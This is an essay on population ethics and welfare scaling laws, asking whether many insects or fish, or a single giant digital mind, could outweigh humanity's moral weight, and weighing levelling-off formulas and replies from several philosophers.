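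Voorhoeve discusses only human patients, but his test also works well when applied to the larger species. If you could save either yourself or a being with a million times your welfare range, it would surely be permissible to save yourself. Human lives therefore remain relevant, and a billion of them can outweigh the life of one larger being, so Lohmar's objection doesn't work against this version.

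But a bee seems to pass the test too. If we imagine being in its position, we could presumably save our own life as well. To exclude the bee, a defender would have to say that only beings with some further ability, such as caring about their own future, may put themselves first. This is probably the best reply available, because humans have this ability and the larger species would too, but thermostats don't.

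Counting only the claims of beings that plan for the future creates two problems. First, newborn babies don't plan for the future either, so a defender must let other people make claims for them and then explain why nobody can do the same for a bee. Second, the rule excludes simple systems regardless of the size of their welfare range. A thermostat wouldn't count because it can't plan, even if it could feel as much as a person.

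Eggel and Martin assume for the sake of argument that animals matter less than humans, and still conclude that animals' lives can outweigh human lives if there are far more animals. They suggest a thousand to one as an example. But they leave open whether an insect's interests are similar enough to a human's to count against human interests at all.

### When humans are the simple systems

People who do add up benefits face a similar problem. Under a power law, the ratio between two minds' welfare ranges depends only on the ratio between their complexities. If the exponent is 2, a silkworm, with about a 100,000th as many neurons as a human, has a ten-billionth of our welfare range. A mind with 100,000 times as many neurons as a human would have ten billion times our range, so a person would matter as little compared with that mind as a silkworm does compared with a person.

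A single mind of this kind would outweigh all eight billion humans, even though humanity would have about 80,000 times as many neurons in total. Exponential laws would produce even larger differences. Under any exponent above 1, some single mind with fewer neurons than humanity has in total would outweigh everyone. If wild fish and soil nematodes are certainly sentient, they outweigh humanity unless the exponent is well above 1. So a power law steep enough to stop them from dominating would also let one giant mind dominate us.

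In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster" that gains far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. Utilitarianism then seems to require them to sacrifice everything. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that software could make something like this monster real. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary".

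Shulman and Bostrom list several ways to create such a mind. Software minds might be cheap to run and easy to copy, and they might feel greater pleasure than a human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason to think that human pleasure is not at its limit. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much, so natural selection favored intense pain more than intense pleasure. An engineer could make a mind whose pleasures were as strong as our worst pains.

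*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that this list confuses one being outweighing us with many beings outweighing us. The distinction matters for scaling laws. Cheap copying produces many ordinary minds, which is the original problem of numbers. Only a wider range of feeling or a larger mind can produce a single being that outweighs humanity.

A defender of a steep law could accept all this. If a mind could suffer ten billion times as much as a person, perhaps its suffering should come first, and the law would still favour humans today because no such mind is known to exist. But someone who chose the steep law because they were sure that human interests should come first can't use this defence.

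Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise for a future that contains super-beneficiaries. Giving those beings 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent would be almost as good for total welfare as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. It could also be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything, because Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to create enormous wealth. A similar compromise with nematodes would be worse for humans, since nematodes create no wealth to share.

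### Insects at a millionth of a human each

The citizens' panel that Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagined gave insects less weight because their sentience is uncertain. In their April 2026 essay in *Ethics*, they also consider the case without that discount. If each of the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects can feel one-millionth as much as an average human, the insects together have as much weight as 10¹³ people, or about 1,200 times as much as humanity. Humanity would outweigh them only if each insect could feel less than about a billionth as much as a person.

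They also imagine a runaway trolley that will either kill your neighbour or destroy a colony of ten million ants. At a millionth of a person each, the ants together have as much weight as ten people, so adding up the weights favours letting your neighbour die.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that if humans have priority because of their sophisticated minds, as many people would say, future AI systems might deserve priority over humans for the same reason. They find it "suspiciously self-serving" to claim that humans are just above the threshold that gives priority over every other animal, while denying that any higher threshold could give another being priority over us. This objection is close to Lohmar's complaint about absolute thresholds, but it applies to any theory that ranks beings by their abilities, whether or not the theory adds up welfare.

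### A law that levels off

A scaling law could avoid both problems if it rose steeply through the simpler animals and then levelled off. A simple example is:

w = n² ÷ (n² + h²)

Here n is a mind's number of neurons, and h is the number of neurons at which a mind reaches half of the greatest possible range. The law is almost the same as a power law with an exponent of 2 when n is far below h, but extra neurons add almost nothing once n is far above h. The table shows the results for different values of h, each divided by the human value, assuming that wild fish are certainly sentient.

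| Half of the greatest range at | Weight of all wild fish (humanity = 1) | Largest possible range (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A pig's 430 million neurons | 67 | 1.00003 |
| A tenth of the human number | 0.17 | 1.01 |
| The human number | 0.003 | 2 |
| Ten times the human number | 0.002 | 101 |
| Never (exponent of 2 throughout) | 0.002 | No limit |

So the levelling off doesn't have to happen exactly at the human level. Humanity outweighs wild fish as long as h is above about 3.5 billion neurons, a 25th of the human number. If h is no more than ten times the human number, no mind can count for more than 101 people. But the acceptable range is still narrow. Its highest value is about 250 times its lowest, while the giant mind in the earlier example has more than ten trillion times as many neurons as a nematode.

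Shulman and Bostrom are sceptical for a similar reason. For a fixed amount of hardware, any exponent other than 1 favours either the smallest possible minds or the largest. Sebo likewise expected the best future population to consist of one or the other. Human-sized minds would be the best use of resources only if the scaling law changed near our own size, which Shulman and Bostrom consider a somewhat unlikely coincidence. The formula above has this feature, because it gives the most welfare per neuron to minds with h neurons.

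The bend would be less suspicious if someone had a reason for it that didn't start from the importance of humans. One possible reason is that a feeling can't get stronger once it takes up a mind's whole attention. Shulman and Bostrom doubt this, because a larger mind might contain a greater amount of such a feeling. Even if the reason is right, a feeling can take up all of a snail's attention too, so the law would level off far below humans and lead back to the equality view.

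Another reason comes from how people treat each other. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel notes that we don't give more moral consideration to people who feel more joy and suffering in everyday life, or to people who are more rational. This suggests that everyone above some "good enough" level counts equally. This reason comes from a belief in human equality, so it doesn't depend on a wish to outrank insects or AI systems.

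But it supports a limit on moral status, not on how much a being can feel. Using it would mean giving up the view that equal amounts of welfare always count equally. The level must also be low enough to include people with severe cognitive disabilities. If the level depends on mental abilities, some animals may reach it too, and the first row of the table shows the danger of levelling off too early.

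A third possibility is that welfare depends on a set of abilities that humans already have in full, and a larger brain would only add precision. This would be a good reason for the law to level off if someone could show that those abilities take billions of neurons. Nobody has identified the abilities or shown that a larger mind couldn't have others that matter just as much.

### Accepting the conclusion or rejecting the principles

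Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that if certain common moral principles are right, recent work on animals and computers implies that humans deserve far less priority than they usually get. One of them is tempted to accept this conclusion, while the other is more inclined to replace or qualify any principle that leads to it.

Lohmar gives two reasons not to trust our sense that the conclusion is absurd. It may come from self-interest or prejudice against other species. It may also come from the difficulty of grasping how many small animals there are, in which case it is weak evidence about whether the moral principles are right. These reasons justify caution, but they don't show that the principles are correct. The intuition that headaches can't outweigh a life also doesn't depend on favouring humans over other species.

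Someone who rejects the principles still has to say what should replace them. Imagining a species with larger minds than ours is a useful test of any replacement, because humans would no longer have the advantage of being the larger minds. Most people would find that absolute priority for the largest benefits fails this test, since it would require saving one member of that species over helping any number of humans whose individual benefits were far smaller.
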